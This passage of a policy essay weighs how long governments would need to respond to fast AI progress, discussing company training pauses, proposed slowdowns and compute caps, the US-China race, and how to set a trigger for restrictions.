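| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | No end date announced |

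OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI's first pause lasted a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume training after the later pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

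These pauses show that a company can stop part of its training within days, without waiting for a law. But they covered only some kinds of work, and those with a known length lasted weeks, whereas an ordinary statute would arrive 16 months after a one-year window had closed. Companies rarely hold back for longer because, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over the company's customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

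Amodei wants companies to undertake a longer slowdown together. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then adds common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He does not propose halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel with regulation, because "passing laws can take time".

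Amodei wants the time for safety research, but a legislature could use it too. Adding one year to a one-year window gives 24 months, four months less than the ordinary statute in the grid needs. Adding two years gives 36 months, enough for the statute but 28 months too short for the treaty.

The specific measures in his second essay would gain much less than a year. Lifland modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a company's models. In the median case, it delayed the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is probably longer because the company has to wait again for each better model. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively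 if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

Lifland also estimated the effect of delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued. His median estimate was that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay. A company can keep improving its algorithms while the run is on hold and use the improvements when it starts.

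The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The model that Lifland and colleagues published in August can predict the effect of such limits. Davidson and Houlden's equations, in which the pace of progress depends on research input to the power 0.6, give a rough idea of the size. A cap that cut a company's research computing to a tenth would reduce both the number of AI researchers it could run and the experiments they could do, so the pace would fall to

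0.1^0.6 = 0.25

of what it was. A one-year window would become a four-year window, long enough for the ordinary statute but not for the treaty. The 0.6 is a guess, and inspectors would have to be able to tell research from work for customers, which uses the same chips.

### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project's own proposal is far more ambitious. In its detailed scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The project recommends this "Plan A" rather than predicting it, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

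Ten more years would be enough for almost any response in the grid, but the two governments would gain most of that time only after reaching an agreement. A reader of the scenario points out that it seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the danger by 2028. That would leave two years before 2030, less than even the Montreal Protocol took from the start of negotiations to entry into force. The reader also thinks a government that alarmed might take over the AI companies, an outcome the scenario leaves out.

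Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. The article takes the economics more seriously. Even if frontier development paused for a couple of years, as it would under Plan A, existing AI could still drive years of innovation and growth as companies built more data centres to run it.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The length of the first pause therefore depends on how far behind the rivals are.

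### Rivals and secret projects

If one country slows down, another might build superintelligence on the original schedule. The slowdown would then give governments no extra time, and the government that had slowed its own companies would have no authority over the foreign project. Amodei gives this as one reason he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

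ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines whether China would keep its pace if the US slowed down. Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months on average, and the article suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. Much of China's progress depends on following closely, because its companies can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, of which distillation recovers about half.

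A slower American industry would also give Chinese companies less to copy. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

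The estimate of how much China gains by following rests on little evidence. ChinaTalk also reports that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where AI carries out long programming tasks by itself. Automated AI research depends most on this skill, so the gap that matters for the window may be smaller than the average gap.

This evidence supports a slowdown of months, perhaps a year, but not a ten-year slowdown by the United States alone. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he expects China would have to take part. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country, since the argument about rivals wouldn't apply to such a pause.

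Governments would take longer to detect a secret project. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A secret project built on that theft would start at the frontier, and foreign authorities might not know about it.

Computing power would still limit such a project. With a sixteenth of the leader's research computing, the secret project would move at about a fifth of the leader's pace, according to the equation above, so a one-year window for the leader would be about five years for the secret project. That leaves time to find the project if someone is looking for it. The risk of theft is also a reason to start restrictions early, before there is a model to steal.

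### Working backwards to a trigger

A government can choose its trigger by starting from the date it wants to beat:

latest trigger = arrival of superintelligence − (detection lag + response time + margin).

The margin allows for mistakes, such as a hurried order with gaps that officials have to close.

Suppose a government has already prepared an emergency order and will accept a 10% chance of being too late. It needs eight months, made up of a four-month detection lag, a one-month response time and a three-month margin. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives in the first year after the automated coder. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within four months. To have eight months, the government must therefore set its trigger four months before the automated coder.

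If the automated coder arrived in July 2027, the trigger would have to fire in March 2027. By the same calculation, an ordinary statute takes 31 months in total, and the trigger would have had to fire in April 2025. If the automated coder arrived in July 2030, the legislative process could start as late as April 2028.

Nobody knows in advance when the automated coder will arrive, so the trigger has to be a measurement that reaches a set value some months earlier. One candidate is the share of a company's research that AI leads, which at Anthropic rose to 26% in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. A trigger set well below full automation would give some warning, but a company that measured its own progress could delay it, so an independent evaluator would have to check the figure.

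A trigger tied to measured AI progress also adjusts if the forecasts are wrong, because it fires earlier or later along with the danger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. A trigger tied to a calendar date would have one of those faults.

The earlier the trigger, the more likely it is to be a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the trigger fires, L the loss that a restriction would then prevent, and C the cost of a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. The restriction is worth imposing if

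p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If L is 19 times as large as C, a 5% chance of real danger is enough to justify acting. If L and C are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. People who disagree about where to put the trigger often disagree more about L and C than about the forecasts.

A false alarm could lead governments to slow AI development needlessly, which would postpone its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour among these benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A false alarm could also make officials less willing to act on the next warning.

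The size of C depends on which measures the trigger sets off. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using today's AI as they do now if companies stopped building anything more powerful. Fist and colleagues want every measure to have low costs, or clear benefits of its own, even if the feared risks never appear. An early trigger could therefore bring in inspectors and reporting duties, which cost little if the alarm is false, while a halt to training would wait for stronger evidence. Christiano would go further and slow AI development now, so that companies and governments have the security and rules they need to stop later.

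A restriction that officials can lift quickly does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. The US government lifted its order against Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. A treaty ratified by several countries would be much harder to suspend, so negotiators would need to be more certain about the trigger or specify in advance how the restriction would end.
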